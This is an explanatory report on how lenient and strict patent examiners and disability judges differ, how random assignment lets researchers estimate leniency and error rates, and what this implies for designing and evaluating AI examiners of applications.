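# Delegating approval decisions to AI: lessons from research on lenient and strict examiners

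## How approval offices decide and what counts as an error

Governments grant many valuable rights and payments by application. An inventor applies for a patent, or a worker with a failing heart applies for disability benefits, and an official makes an approval decision by comparing the file with a legal standard and ruling yes or no. US offices often assign similar files to officials more or less at random. By studying these assignments, economists have found that the result depends a good deal on which official gets the file.

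The research now has a practical use because an AI model can read an application, search the records and draft a ruling. In this report, an AI examiner is a model that issues or recommends the approval decision. What can the people who design and oversee AI examiners learn from the officials who decide applications now?

The US Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office) has strong reasons to consider delegating approval decisions to AI. According to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, the backlog of unexamined applications reached about 838,000 in January 2025. The Patent Office has since required examiners to review more applications, cut their training and widened the use of AI search tools. By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000, though the average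 wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, thinks examiners could shorten the review process to one year by using AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Examiners would still make the decisions, but it would be a small step from tools that find the evidence to tools that draft the ruling.

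### A US patent application

A patent lets its owner exclude others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years. The application contains a specification, which describes the invention, and a set of claims. The examiner judges the claims, which define what the owner could stop others from doing.

According to Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (2014), the Patent Office sends each application to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same technical field. The unit's supervisor then assigns it to an examiner at random, or occasionally according to who has a backlog. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025) reports a slightly different account from patent officials, who said supervisors assign applications by workload. In both accounts, supervisors do not match strong or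 weak applications to particular examiners, which is the condition researchers need.

The examiner then searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, applications and publications that bear on whether the invention is new. An examiner has roughly 20 hours on average for a case and spends 40 to 50 percent of that time searching. An examiner can reject a claim without a search if it covers something nobody may patent, such as a law of nature, if the invention has no use, or if the application does not describe the invention clearly enough. To reject a claim for lack of novelty, the examiner must find a single earlier document that covers the claimed invention. Rejecting a claim as obvious takes the most work, because the examiner must start from a document that covers part of the invention, add others, and explain why a person of ordinary skill in the field would have combined them.

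Hans Oetiker's patent application for a hose clamp shows how such an explanation can fail. His clamp had a hook that held it in position before assembly. The examiner rejected the claims as obvious by combining Oetiker's own earlier clamp patent with a patent on a plastic hook-and-eye fastener for clothing, reasoning that garments commonly use hooks. The Patent Office's appeal board agreed, but the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, reversed the rejection. Newman (1992), in *In Re Hans Oetiker*, wrote for the court that nobody had shown why a person with a hose-clamp problem would look to garment fasteners.

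After the search, the examiner sends the applicant a first office action, a letter that accepts or rejects each claim and gives reasons. Most applicants get at least some claims rejected at this stage. They can argue against the rejection or amend the claims, usually to narrow them. The examiner then either allows the patent or issues a final rejection. Even after a final rejection, the applicant can pay for further examination or appeal to the board and then to the courts. Amendments make it harder to count right and wrong approvals, because granting the narrowed claims may be correct even if granting the original ones would have been a mistake.

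The examiner must presume that an application meets the legal requirements, so, as Frakes and Wasserman stress, an examiner who does not set out a basis for rejection has to grant the patent. Judge Newman likewise wrote that the examiner must first make a case against patentability, and that if the examiner does not, the applicant is entitled to the patent without doing anything more. Judge Plager, who agreed with her in a separate opinion, wrote that the examiner "cannot sit mum" while the applicant guesses at a secret objection.

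This makes approval the default, so the office grants an application unless the examiner justifies a rejection in writing. An examiner who strongly suspects that an invention is not new must still approve it if time runs out before they find the document that proves it.

An AI examiner would work under the same rule, but the rule may not have the same effects. A search tool that misses the decisive document makes a grant more likely, just as a tired human does. But examiners lean towards approval partly because rejections take work to write, and a language model can write a plausible one in seconds. Its reasons might not survive the kind of reading the Federal Circuit gave to the garment hook. Faster drafting could weaken the default by producing good rejections that no human had time to write, or by producing bad ones.

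### A US disability claim

Social Security Disability Insurance pays a monthly benefit to workers who have paid into the programme and can no longer work. The average benefit was $1,282 in 2021. Applicants meet the legal standard if they are unable to do "any substantial gainful activity" because of a medical condition that has lasted or is expected to last at least 12 months, or is expected to result in death. In 2022, substantial gainful activity meant earning $1,350 a month or more.

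A disability claim begins at a local field office, whose staff check current earnings and help to assemble the job history and medical records. The file then goes to a disability examiner in a state agency. *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) describes the appeals that can follow. If the examiner refuses the claim, the claimant can ask for reconsideration, in which another examiner in the same agency reviews the file. After a second refusal, the claimant can request a hearing before an administrative law judge (ALJ), usually in person and often with a lawyer or other representative. Further appeals go to the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council and then to the federal courts. A first decision takes about three months, and the whole process averages nearly two years for those who appeal.

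State examiners and ALJs apply the same five-step test, set out in the Social Security Administration's *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025). They follow the steps in a fixed order and stop at the first one that settles the claim.

1. Is the claimant doing substantial gainful work? If so, the official refuses.
2. Is the condition severe, and does it last long enough? If not, the official refuses.
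3. Does the condition match, or equal in severity, one on an official list of impairments? If so, the official approves without looking at age, education or work history.
4. Can the claimant still do a past job? If so, the official refuses.
5. Given age, education, experience and remaining capacities, could the claimant adjust to other work? If so, the official refuses; if not, the official approves.

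Between the third and fourth steps, the official assesses the claimant's "residual functional capacity", or what they can still do physically and mentally. The last two steps depend on this assessment, which leaves far more room for judgement than a check of earnings.

The default outcome for disability claims is close to the reverse of the one for patents. Under the Social Security Act, a claimant must supply medical evidence, and the agency refuses claims without it. The agency has to produce its own evidence only at the fifth step, about other work the claimant could do. An AI examiner that overlooks a document in a patent search therefore tends to approve an application it should have refused, while one that overlooks a hospital record tends to refuse a claimant it should have approved.

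### Two errors, and two ways in which examiners differ

An approval decision can be wrong in two ways. A false accept approves an application that fails the legal standard, and a false reject refuses one that meets it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an examiner decides 1,000 applications, 600 of which actually meet the standard.

| | Meets the standard | Fails the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 540 (correct) | 100 (false accepts) |
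| **Refused** | 60 (false rejects) | 300 (correct) |

This examiner approves 640 applications, or 64 percent, a share that patent researchers call the grant rate and disability researchers call the allowance rate. The examiner makes 160 errors, of which 100 are false accepts. Those false accepts can be reported as 25 percent of the applications that deserve refusal (100 of 400) or as about 16 percent of the approvals (100 of 640). Published error rates are easy to misread when it is unclear which percentage is meant.

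Given the same applications, a second examiner who reads evidence equally well but requires less of it might approve 585 of the good applications and 200 of the bad ones. She wrongly refuses only 15 people but makes twice as many false accepts as the first examiner. The two differ in leniency, the tendency to approve compared with others who receive similar cases. A third examiner might approve 580 good applications and 60 bad ones. He approves 640 in total, the same as the first examiner, but makes 80 errors instead of 160. He has more skill, meaning that he is better at telling qualifying from non-qualifying applications at any level of leniency.

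A decision-maker approves an application when the probability that it qualifies is above some threshold, and a more lenient decision-maker has a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold moves cases from the bottom row of the table to the top, including both applications that qualify and ones that don't. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *A* be the harm from a false accept and *R* the harm from a false reject. If an application has probability *p* of qualifying, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A* from approving it and *pR* from refusing it, so approval does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). This threshold is one half if the two errors are equally harmful, and three quarters if a false accept does three times as much harm as a false reject.

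Judge Plager's opinion in the Oetiker case says that the applicant gets the patent if the evidence for and against obviousness balances. Read as a threshold, this means approving when the chance of validity is at least one half, which amounts to treating wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals as equally bad. But the rule covers only evidence that somebody has already found. An examiner who privately puts the chance of validity at 30 percent but has no document to cite must still approve, so the presumption in the applicant's favour lowers the working threshold below one half.

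Human officials seldom state the threshold they use, and each has his or her own. An office using an AI examiner could in principle apply a single probability threshold to every case, which would make decisions more consistent. The threshold would be meaningful only if the model's probabilities were accurate, so that about 70 of every 100 applications it rated at 70 percent qualified. To check this, the office would need to know which applications qualified.

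### Why the right answer is rarely known

Outsiders can see the rows of the table, which show what an examiner decided, but almost never the columns, which show what the applications deserved. The office publishes that an examiner approved 640 applications, but no register lists which of them deserved approval. Researchers can estimate leniency from approval totals alone, provided that examiners handle similar mixes of applications. Skill is much harder to estimate because it depends on whether each decision was correct.

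Errors are hard to identify partly because of the standards. Obviousness depends on what an imaginary person of ordinary skill would have thought, and disability depends on whether claimants could do jobs they have never tried. In Oetiker's case, an examiner and an appeal board gave one answer and three judges gave the other, which counts as correct mainly because it came last. Novelty is also hard to prove, though it seems more factual, because it requires showing that no earlier document anywhere describes the invention, in a literature that includes more than 12 million US patents.

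The decision also changes the evidence used to check it, so later employment does not reliably show whether a disability award was correct. Hoynes and colleagues estimate that an award lowers employment by 22 percentage points four years later among applicants whose result depended on which judge they drew. Beneficiaries who are not working may be unable to work, or may have stopped because they received the benefit. Later employment is also an unreliable check on refusals, because many refused applicants stay out of work, which can reflect age or a poor local job market as well as illness.

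The archive of past decisions is an obvious but poor substitute for the truth for anyone building an AI examiner. A model that perfectly copied the first examiner in the table would score 100 percent agreement and reproduce all 160 of that examiner's errors.

Researchers have therefore turned to stand-ins, and the best known for patents is later invalidation. Challengers can attack a granted patent in federal court or before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the Patent Office's own tribunal. GAO reported in 2025 that courts find about 40 percent of litigated patents invalid, and that the board wholly or partly invalidated around a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal year 2023. Neither figure is the Patent Office's error rate. Fewer than 1 percent of patents are ever challenged at the board, and the Patent Office argues that weak patents reach court more often because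 accused infringers tend to pay for licences on strong ones. Challengers can also spend far more on searching than an examiner can, and in most of the board cases that the Patent Office studied, the examiner had never seen the prior art that the challenger used. At these rates, the board wholly or partly invalidates fewer than about one patent in 300, so its record confirms very few false accepts and leaves the status of nearly all other patents open. Because these challenges concern only granted patents, they also cannot show how many inventors were wrongly refused.

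Companies often seek patents for the same invention in several countries, so researchers can compare the US office's decisions with those of foreign offices. If the European or Japanese office refuses an application that the US office granted, a researcher has some reason to suspect a false accept, and the opposite pattern suggests a possible false reject. The comparison is rough because the laws differ, the claims may have changed from one office to the next, and applicants mostly file abroad for inventions they think are worth the fees.

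Appeals provide second opinions on refusals, including a great many in disability cases. But an administrative law judge who approves a claim that a state examiner refused has not necessarily found a mistake. Claimants often bring new medical evidence to the hearing, and some have become sicker during the wait. Appeals also give a one-sided picture of errors, because applicants who were wrongly approved have no reason to appeal.

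The cleanest stand-in for a known correct answer is blind re-review, in which a second qualified person decides the same file without knowing the first result. Offices rarely do exactly this. The Patent Office's quality reviewers check about 12,000 randomly chosen office actions a year, around 1 percent of the total. In fiscal year 2023 they found that 92 to 98 percent of the actions complied with each of four legal requirements, and 84 percent complied with all four. Random selection avoids the selection bias in court cases, but the reviewers see the examiner's finished work, and their sample includes rejections as well as grants, so the remaining 16 percent is not a rate of false accepts. In 2021 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended randomly selecting applications for "parallel examination", which is closer to a blind test.

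Even that would measure only agreement. Two examiners who search the same databases for the same 20 hours can both miss the same Japanese journal article. An office could have an AI examiner repeat an examination a hundred times for very little money, but if the model cannot find or understand that article, all hundred results will agree and be wrong. To catch such errors, the second reader, whether a person or a system, has to be able to find and understand material that the first misses.

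## How random assignment reveals leniency and what it leaves hidden

When an office assigns files at random, a lasting gap in examiners' approval rates must come from the examiners, not their cases. Studies that rely on this are called leniency designs. Economists mostly use them to learn how approval affects people and firms, such as whether a patent helps a startup grow.

### From a lottery to an estimate

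Comparing the growth of startups with and without patents doesn't show how much a patent helps, because a firm with better engineers is more likely to get a patent and would probably have grown faster anyway. The ideal experiment would grant patents at random. No office does this, but the US Patent Office comes close when it assigns applications to examiners by chance. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a practical guide to the method, reports that many art units assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, and others give each incoming application to the first available examiner. Assignment is random only among the examiners working in one art unit at the time, so researchers compare each examiner with colleagues in the same unit and year.

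As a hypothetical example, suppose two examiners in one unit each draw 1,000 applications from startups. The lenient examiner approves a share *a*₁ = 0.7 of them and the strict one a share *a*₂ = 0.5. Five years later, the lenient examiner's applicants have filed 2.4 further applications each on average, and the strict examiner's applicants 2.2. Chance made the two groups alike, so the gap of 0.2 must come from the extra patents. But only 20 in every 100 applicants owe their patent to the draw. The effect per patent is therefore 0.2 / 0.2, or one further application. In general, if *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the average outcomes in the two groups:

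effect of approval = (*Y*₁ − *Y*₂) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂)

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the examiner, who changes the chance of approval for reasons unrelated to the applicant's merits. The estimate covers only compliers, the applicants whose result depends on which examiner they get. It excludes inventions that every examiner would approve or that every examiner would refuse.

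Real offices have thousands of examiners, and some have decided few cases. By luck alone, an examiner whose true approval rate is 60 percent could approve anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent of a sample of 100 cases, so raw approval rates exaggerate how much examiners differ. When a strong startup wins a patent, that approval also raises its examiner's rate, so the measure of leniency partly reflects the startup's quality, an influence that random assignment was supposed to remove.

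The remedy is to leave each applicant's own case out of the examiner's approval rate. If an examiner decided *n* applications and granted *g* of them, the leave-one-out approval rate is (*g* − 1)/(*n* − 1) for an application the examiner granted and *g*/(*n* − 1) for one the examiner refused. An examiner who granted three of five applications would have a rate of 50 percent for the three granted applications and 75 percent for the two refused ones.

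Researchers then compare this rate with the art unit's average. If that average includes the applicant's own case, a bias returns, usually in the opposite direction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE), which leaves the applicant's case out when it estimates how the examiner differs from others in the unit. With many examiners, the result equals the average of the two-examiner calculation across every pair, with more weight on pairs that differ more in leniency.

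### What a first patent does for a startup

*What is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2017) is the best-known study to use this lottery. It uses the Patent Office's internal records, which include refused applications, to study all 34,215 first-time applications that US startups had filed since 2001 and that had a final decision by the end of 2013. The median examiner granted 61.5 percent of applications. Startups assigned an examiner at the 75th percentile of leniency were 11.8 percentage points more likely to get a patent than those assigned one at the 25th.

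Winning a first patent raised employment growth over the next five years by 54.5 percentage points and sales growth by 79.5. For the average startup, this meant 16 more employees and $10.6 million more in sales over the period. A first patent also raised the chance of getting venture capital in the next three years by 47 percent. Second and third patents had little detectable effect on growth or venture funding, which suggests that the first one helps mainly by reassuring investors who know little about the firm. *Patent Awards Stoke Startup Growth* (2017), NBER's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports results that fit this explanation. The effect was strong in information technology, where founders tend to be young, and weaker in biochemistry, where investors can look at a founder's earlier scientific work.

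Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed 32,514 of these applications to illustrate a five-step checklist for leniency designs:

1. Use knowledge of the office to establish that assignment is random, and among which examiners. If the office assigns files in batches, treat each batch as a single draw when calculating the uncertainty.
2. Check that lenient and strict examiners received similar applications.
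3. Estimate the effect with UJIVE and compare the result with those of other methods.
4. Test whether examiners rank applications consistently enough for the estimate to make sense.
5. Describe the compliers, to see whether the result might hold for other applicants.

The third step gave these estimates of how much a first patent raises the chance of later success, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

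| Later outcome | UJIVE | Original leniency measure | Plain comparison of winners and losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files another application | 17.3 (5.5) | 26.5 (2.3) | 23.4 (0.6) |
| Has another application approved | 25.9 (5.0) | 25.0 (2.0) | 22.3 (0.5) |
| Has a later patent cited | 18.3 (4.9) | 21.0 (2.0) | 16.4 (0.5) |

In the re-analysis, a first patent still leads to more innovation, but the estimated effect on further applications is about a third smaller than with the original measure, and the standard errors are more than twice as large. The original method treated each examiner's leniency as known when it was only an estimate, which made the results look too precise. The re-analysis covered patenting and citations but not jobs or sales, so the growth figures still depend on the original method. It seems safer to believe that a first patent helps a startup grow than to rely on the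 figure of 16 employees.

The fifth step showed no statistically significant differences between the compliers and the other startups, but one gap is suggestive. Among applications also filed in Europe, the European Patent Office approved 37 percent overall but an estimated 20 percent of those whose US result depended on which examiner they were assigned. The estimate is imprecise, but a lower rate makes sense if the choice of examiner matters most for borderline inventions.

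### Three assumptions and how they fail

Assignment at the Patent Office is less random than the word "lottery" implies. In *Patent Examiner Specialization* (2018), Righi and Simcoe examined 2.7 million applications and found that examiners specialise even within their art units. Applications with similar wording were more likely to go to the same examiner, even within the same narrow technology class. Specialisation was stronger in biotechnology, chemistry and mechanical engineering than in computing, and more specialised examiners granted fewer patents. Startups with strict examiners may therefore work on different technologies from startups with lenient ones, and the technology itself could affect their growth. But Righi and Simcoe found no evidence that supervisors send the broadest or most important applications to particular examiners.

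The checks of random assignment by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues are only partly reassuring. Seven of the eight characteristics showed no statistically significant imbalance between lenient and strict examiners. The eighth, a group of patent classes, did show one, and this is where examiners' specialisation would appear. The most direct checks on an application's quality, which used European and Japanese decisions, were very imprecise. The European check found an imbalance of about 1 percentage point with a standard error of 21, so it could easily have missed a large one.

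**Exclusion** means that the examiner affects the outcome only through the approval decision. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can fail in criminal courts, because the judge who decides whether to jail a defendant may also set fines and the length of the sentence. If judges who jail more defendants also set higher fines and longer sentences, a researcher can't tell which of these affected the defendant's later life.

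Patents have a similar problem. Schuster (2023), in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, found that patents from lenient examiners tend to be broader, are worth more to their owners and produce a larger stock market response. A startup that would have got a patent from any examiner can therefore still gain by drawing a lenient one. The formula attributes this gain to the extra patents, and dividing by a small gap in approval rates magnifies the error. With a gap of 11.8 points, a gain that raised average growth by one percentage point would add about 8.5 points to the estimated effect of a patent. Schuster's findings are a good reason to doubt exclusion when the outcome is growth or sales, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider it plausible for patents because examiners make relatively narrow decisions.

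**Monotonicity** means that a lenient examiner would approve everything a stricter colleague would approve. Equivalently, all examiners rank applications in the same order and differ only in their thresholds for approval. It fails if, for example, one examiner is strict about obvious inventions but relaxed about vague claims, while a colleague does the opposite. Some applicants would then be refused a patent because they drew the more lenient of the two. The calculation counts the effect of a patent on these applicants with the wrong sign, so if they would have gained the most from one, the estimated effect could be negative even though patents help everyone.

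Coulibaly and colleagues derived a test for such failures. If harsher judges detain everyone that more lenient ones would detain, then the share of defendants who are detained and later reoffend can't fall as judges get harsher, and the same holds for any other later outcome. On court data, the test rejected the leniency design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. Since they took random assignment as given, the failure was in exclusion or monotonicity, but the test doesn't show which.

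These failures may not always matter much. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite Henrik Sigstad's work on panels of judges, where researchers can see disagreements directly because several judges decide the same case. The judges often broke monotonicity, but not by enough to bias the estimates much. A weaker condition is also enough, which is that the examiners who would grant an application are on average more lenient than those who would refuse it. The startup data passed a test of that condition, though the test would probably catch only large violations.

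### What a gap in approval rates proves

Approval rates also say something about errors. Suppose two officials decide the same pool of cases and approve shares *a*₁ and *a*₂. Let *u* be the share that only the first official approves and *v* the share that only the second approves. The cases they both approve cancel out, so *a*₁ − *a*₂ = *u* − *v*. They disagree on *u* + *v* of the cases, which can't be smaller than the difference between *u* and *v*. So:

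share of cases in dispute ≥ |*a*₁ − *a*₂|

If every case has one right answer, exactly one of the two officials is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least the difference between their approval rates, |*a*₁ − *a*₂|. With random assignment, this holds approximately even if the officials never see the same file, because each approval rate estimates the share of the whole pool that the official would have approved.

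The two patent examiners' approval rates differ by 11.8 points, so their error rates must add up to at least 11.8 percent, and at least one of them gets 5.9 percent or more of cases wrong. The bound doesn't show which one. It also assumes that each case has one right answer, which isn't true when an applicant amends the claims for one examiner but not for the other.

The true error rates can be far above this minimum. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applications qualify and three officials each decide all of them:

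| Official | Good ones granted | Bad ones granted | Approval rate | False rejects | False accepts | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 160 | 70% | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| B | 460 | 40 | 50% | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| C | 400 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The approval rates of A and B differ by 20 points, and their error rates add up to 40 percent. B and C have the same approval rate, so the bound for them is zero, yet their error rates add up to 48 percent. An office that monitored only approval rates would question A but not C.

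Whether A or B is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Replacing A with B would prevent 120 false accepts and cause 80 false rejects, which is an improvement if a false reject does less than one and a half times as much harm as a false accept. C makes more errors of both kinds than B, so C is less skilled and is the worse choice however the two harms are weighed.

B and C also violate monotonicity, under which two equally lenient officials would make identical decisions. B approves at least 60 good applications that C refuses, and C approves at least 60 bad ones that B refuses.

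### How skill hides inside leniency

Researchers need to observe at least some of the errors to separate skill from leniency. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, did this for radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals, where patients are assigned to radiologists more or less at random. A patient with untreated pneumonia usually gets worse and comes back, so the researchers counted a new pneumonia diagnosis within ten days as a miss. False alarms were harder to identify, because a patient who recovers after treatment may or may not have had pneumonia.

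Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of radiologists' miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2 to 1.8 percent.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If they had differed only in their thresholds, they would have missed fewer, so some radiologists must have been worse at reading the X-rays. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite the study as a reason to doubt monotonicity, and say that skill accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in leniency. The less skilled radiologists also set lower thresholds. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu think this was sensible, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, so a doctor who is often unsure should lean towards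 a diagnosis.

For the same reason, making every official approve at the same rate can do harm. Suppose a false reject does three times as much harm as a false accept, and C, knowing that she reads evidence poorly, lowers her threshold and approves 560 good applications and 260 bad ones. If each false accept counts as one unit of harm, she does 260 + 3 × 40 = 380 units. The office then orders every official to approve exactly 600, the number that qualify. With the same skill, C might approve 460 good applications and 140 bad ones, which does 140 + 3 × 140 = 560 units of harm, almost half as much again. In Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's model of radiologists, policies that improve skill likewise did better than uniform guidelines.

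### What it would take to evaluate an AI examiner

An AI examiner's leniency is easier to measure than a person's. The office can run the model on files that humans have already decided and count the disagreements, without random assignment. But this doesn't show whether the human or the model was right, or how the model's decisions would affect applicants.

If one model decided every case by the same threshold, there would be no lenient and strict examiners to compare, so the natural experiment behind the startup study would disappear. To learn what effects its decisions have, an office would need to route applications at random. It could send some to the model and others to people, but more than the approval rate would change. The model might work faster, explain rejections differently or bargain harder over claims, so the exclusion restriction would fail.

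A cleaner design would use one model and vary its threshold at random, requiring a probability of at least 55 percent for approval in some cases and 65 percent in others. Any application that passed at 65 would also pass at 55, so monotonicity would hold by construction, as long as the model always gave the same file the same score. The model's speed and wording could also stay the same. Applicants who scored between the two thresholds would be approved or rejected by chance. This already happens to borderline applicants when examiners are assigned at random, but an office might find it harder to defend a lottery it had set up on purpose.

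To learn who was right, the office would also need independent evidence of whether an application qualified, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the model or from anyone influenced by its ruling. Ideally it would cover refused applications as well as approved ones. Foreign patent decisions cover both, and an office that routed applications at random could use these decisions to compare the model with human examiners even if the two never decided the same file. But only 3,287 of the 32,514 startup applications had a European decision on record, and 1,206 had a Japanese one. At the European rate of about one in ten, an office that wanted 1,000 foreign decisions for the model and 1,000 for its human examiners would have to route roughly 20,000 applications at random. It would then have to wait for the European examiners to decide, and they would have to do so without looking at the American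 result.

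## How much the outcome depends on who decides

Disability judges seem to differ from one another more than patent examiners do. In the startup study by Farre-Mensa and colleagues, moving an application from an examiner at the 25th percentile of leniency to one at the 75th raised the chance of a patent by about 12 percentage points. For a typical disability claim, the same move between judges would raise the chance of being awarded benefits by 20 points, according to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017).

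### Experience and patent grants

Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,960 patent applications filed in January 2001. By June 2008 the Patent Office had granted 72 percent of them. The sample involved 2,797 examiners, or fewer than four applications each, which is too few to estimate any one examiner's grant rate. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) credits the study with showing a wide spread of individual grant rates, but it has no such figure. It compares groups of examiners by experience, within the same art unit. The regressions imply these averages:

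| Years at the Patent Office | Applications granted | Grants made without any rejection | Earlier patents the examiner cited, per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 66.3% | 10.5% | 6.6 |
| 2–4 | 72.0% | 16.5% | 6.2 |
| 5–7 | 77.3% | 21.6% | 5.6 |
| 8 or more | 77.5% | 23.8% | 4.8 |

Experienced examiners grant more and cite less prior art. An earlier version of the study, *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* (Lemley and Sampat, 2009), also linked search habits to leniency among equally experienced examiners. Examiners who had found 75 percent of the earlier patents cited in their grants themselves, with applicants supplying the rest, had a grant rate about 8 percentage points lower than those who had found only 14 percent. A referee objected that this share also depends on how much applicants cite, and the published version counts the examiner's own citations instead.

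Lemley and Sampat doubt that veterans grant more applications because they are quicker to see what is patentable and negotiate the claims down to it. Veterans are also more likely to grant an application at the first reading, before any negotiation. The difference didn't arise because strict examiners left, since those who quit by the end of 2006 had granted at about the same rate as the rest. Senior examiners may be lax because they can approve applications without a supervisor's signature, but this would hardly explain why examiners with two to four years' experience already granted more than newcomers, since fewer than 10 percent of them had that authority. The remaining explanations include outdated technical knowledge and the heavier quotas that come with promotion, which the next section takes up.

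European decisions offer a partial check on whether the newcomers or the veterans were right, because applicants had also filed 2,761 of the applications at the European Patent Office. American examiners' experience made no detectable difference to their decisions on applications that the European office granted, but when it had turned an application down, examiners with eight or more years' experience had a grant rate 12 percentage points higher than newcomers did. If the European decisions were right, the veterans' extra grants were mostly false accepts.

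That evidence is weaker than it looks. Newcomers already granted 89 percent of the applications that succeeded in Europe, so veterans had little room to grant more. The two experience effects, 3 and 12 points, also differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so the difference could easily be chance. *High-Impact Innovations and Hidden Gender Disparities in Inventor-Evaluator Networks* (2024) likewise reports that experienced examiners grant more applications, especially for unconventional inventions. Veterans may be better at recognising odd but good ideas, or they may stop searching sooner when prior art is hard to find.

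### The hiring year

Data from a single month can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of when an examiner was hired. An examiner with eight years' experience in 2001 had joined by about 1993, and might be lenient because of those years on the job or because they had learned it in a lenient period.

Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Patent Office Cohorts*, separated the two by following examiners over time. They combined data on 1,956,493 applications filed since March 2001 with personnel records obtained through freedom of information requests. They then compared examiners hired in different years, holding constant the examiner's experience, the year of the decision and features of the application. The grant rate of examiners hired in 1993 was about 11 percentage points higher than that of examiners hired in the late 2000s, a relative difference of 16 percent.

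Frakes and Wasserman think that new examiners pick up a style from the office's culture and training, and then keep it. The Patent Office began a large quality drive in 2003 and 2004, and grant rates fell somewhat among examiners of every generation. But examiners who joined afterwards had lower grant rates from the start, and their rates stayed lower than those of longer-serving colleagues deciding in the same year.

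This change in the mid-2000s is more convincing than the 11-point total. An examiner's experience is the current year minus the hiring year, so no data can fully separate steady trends in all three without a further assumption. A gradual decline from one hiring year to the next could partly be due to experience or the current year. A sudden break between examiners hired before and after a particular policy is much harder to explain that way.

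An AI examiner would also get its habits from training, but those habits could change much faster across an office. Human examiners in an office were hired over several decades, so a new training policy changes the office's decisions slowly, whereas replacing an AI model could change the leniency of every decision at once. An application that would have passed in February might fail in March, and comparing examiners within the office wouldn't reveal the change because they would all have changed together. The office could check for a difference beforehand by running both models on the same old files.

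### Whether different cases explain the gaps

The patent comparisons depend on lenient and strict examiners receiving similar applications. Researchers who treated assignment as random relied partly on Lemley and Sampat's interviews with about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors.

Righi and Simcoe, whose work on specialisation the previous section described, tested each art unit in each year for whether applications on the same narrow technology clustered with particular examiners. Under random assignment, about 1 percent of the tests should have shown significant clustering at the threshold they used, but 25 percent did. The share was 56 percent in chemical and materials engineering and below 1 percent in computer architecture and software.

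Examiners who were one standard deviation more specialised had grant rates about 3 percentage points lower. Righi and Simcoe suggest that specialists find prior art more easily because they know the field. If so, an examiner should be stricter with applications in her main specialty than with the few she handles outside it, but they found almost no such difference. Specialists may instead have lower grant rates because they work on technologies where fewer applications deserve a patent.

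Specialisation is unlikely to explain why veteran examiners are lenient. Examiners become more specialised the longer they stay, and specialists grant less often, so specialisation should make veterans stricter. It is a bigger problem for studies of how patents affect their owners. Sithole (2024), in *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs*, estimated such an effect three times using the same applications and outcome, changing only the statistical adjustment for technology and other characteristics. The estimates ranged from 0.042 to 0.129.

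### How far disability judges differ

GAO analysed about 3.3 million decisions that administrative law judges made on adult disability claims between fiscal years 2007 and 2015. The allowance rates of judges at the 5th and 95th percentiles differed by 55 percentage points. For a typical claim, meaning one with average values on everything in GAO's statistical model, the estimated gap was still 46 points, with the strict judge allowing 42 percent of such claims and the lenient judge 88 percent.

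The model controlled for the claimant's age and main impairment, whether the claimant had a representative, and whether medical or vocational experts took part. It also controlled for the judge's background, the hearing office, the use of video, and unemployment and poverty in the claimant's state. Hearing offices also differed, but the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles was only 19 points.

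GAO had no measure of how severe a claimant's condition was or what work the claimant could still do, which are central to the legal test. The missing data matter less because hearing offices assign cases in rotation, which should give the judges in an office a similar mix of severe and mild cases. GAO included only claims that should have been assigned this way. It also left out approvals that judges made from the file without a hearing, so the 46 points apply only to claims that went to a hearing, which are probably harder to decide, on average, than the caseload as a whole.

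*Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), a report by the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General, gives more recent figures. In fiscal year 2023, 1,062 judges each disposed of more than 200 cases. On average they allowed 57 percent of the claims they decided, but individual rates ranged from 6 to 95 percent. Those extremes weren't typical, as most judges' rates had been between 40 and 70 percent over the previous five years. But even within one office, which the report doesn't name, one judge allowed 91 percent and another 21 percent.

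By the disagreement bound from the previous section, if these two judges drew their cases from the same pool of claims, they would disagree on at least 70 percent of the pool. If every claim also has one right answer, at least one of the judges would get at least 35 percent of all the claims in the pool wrong.

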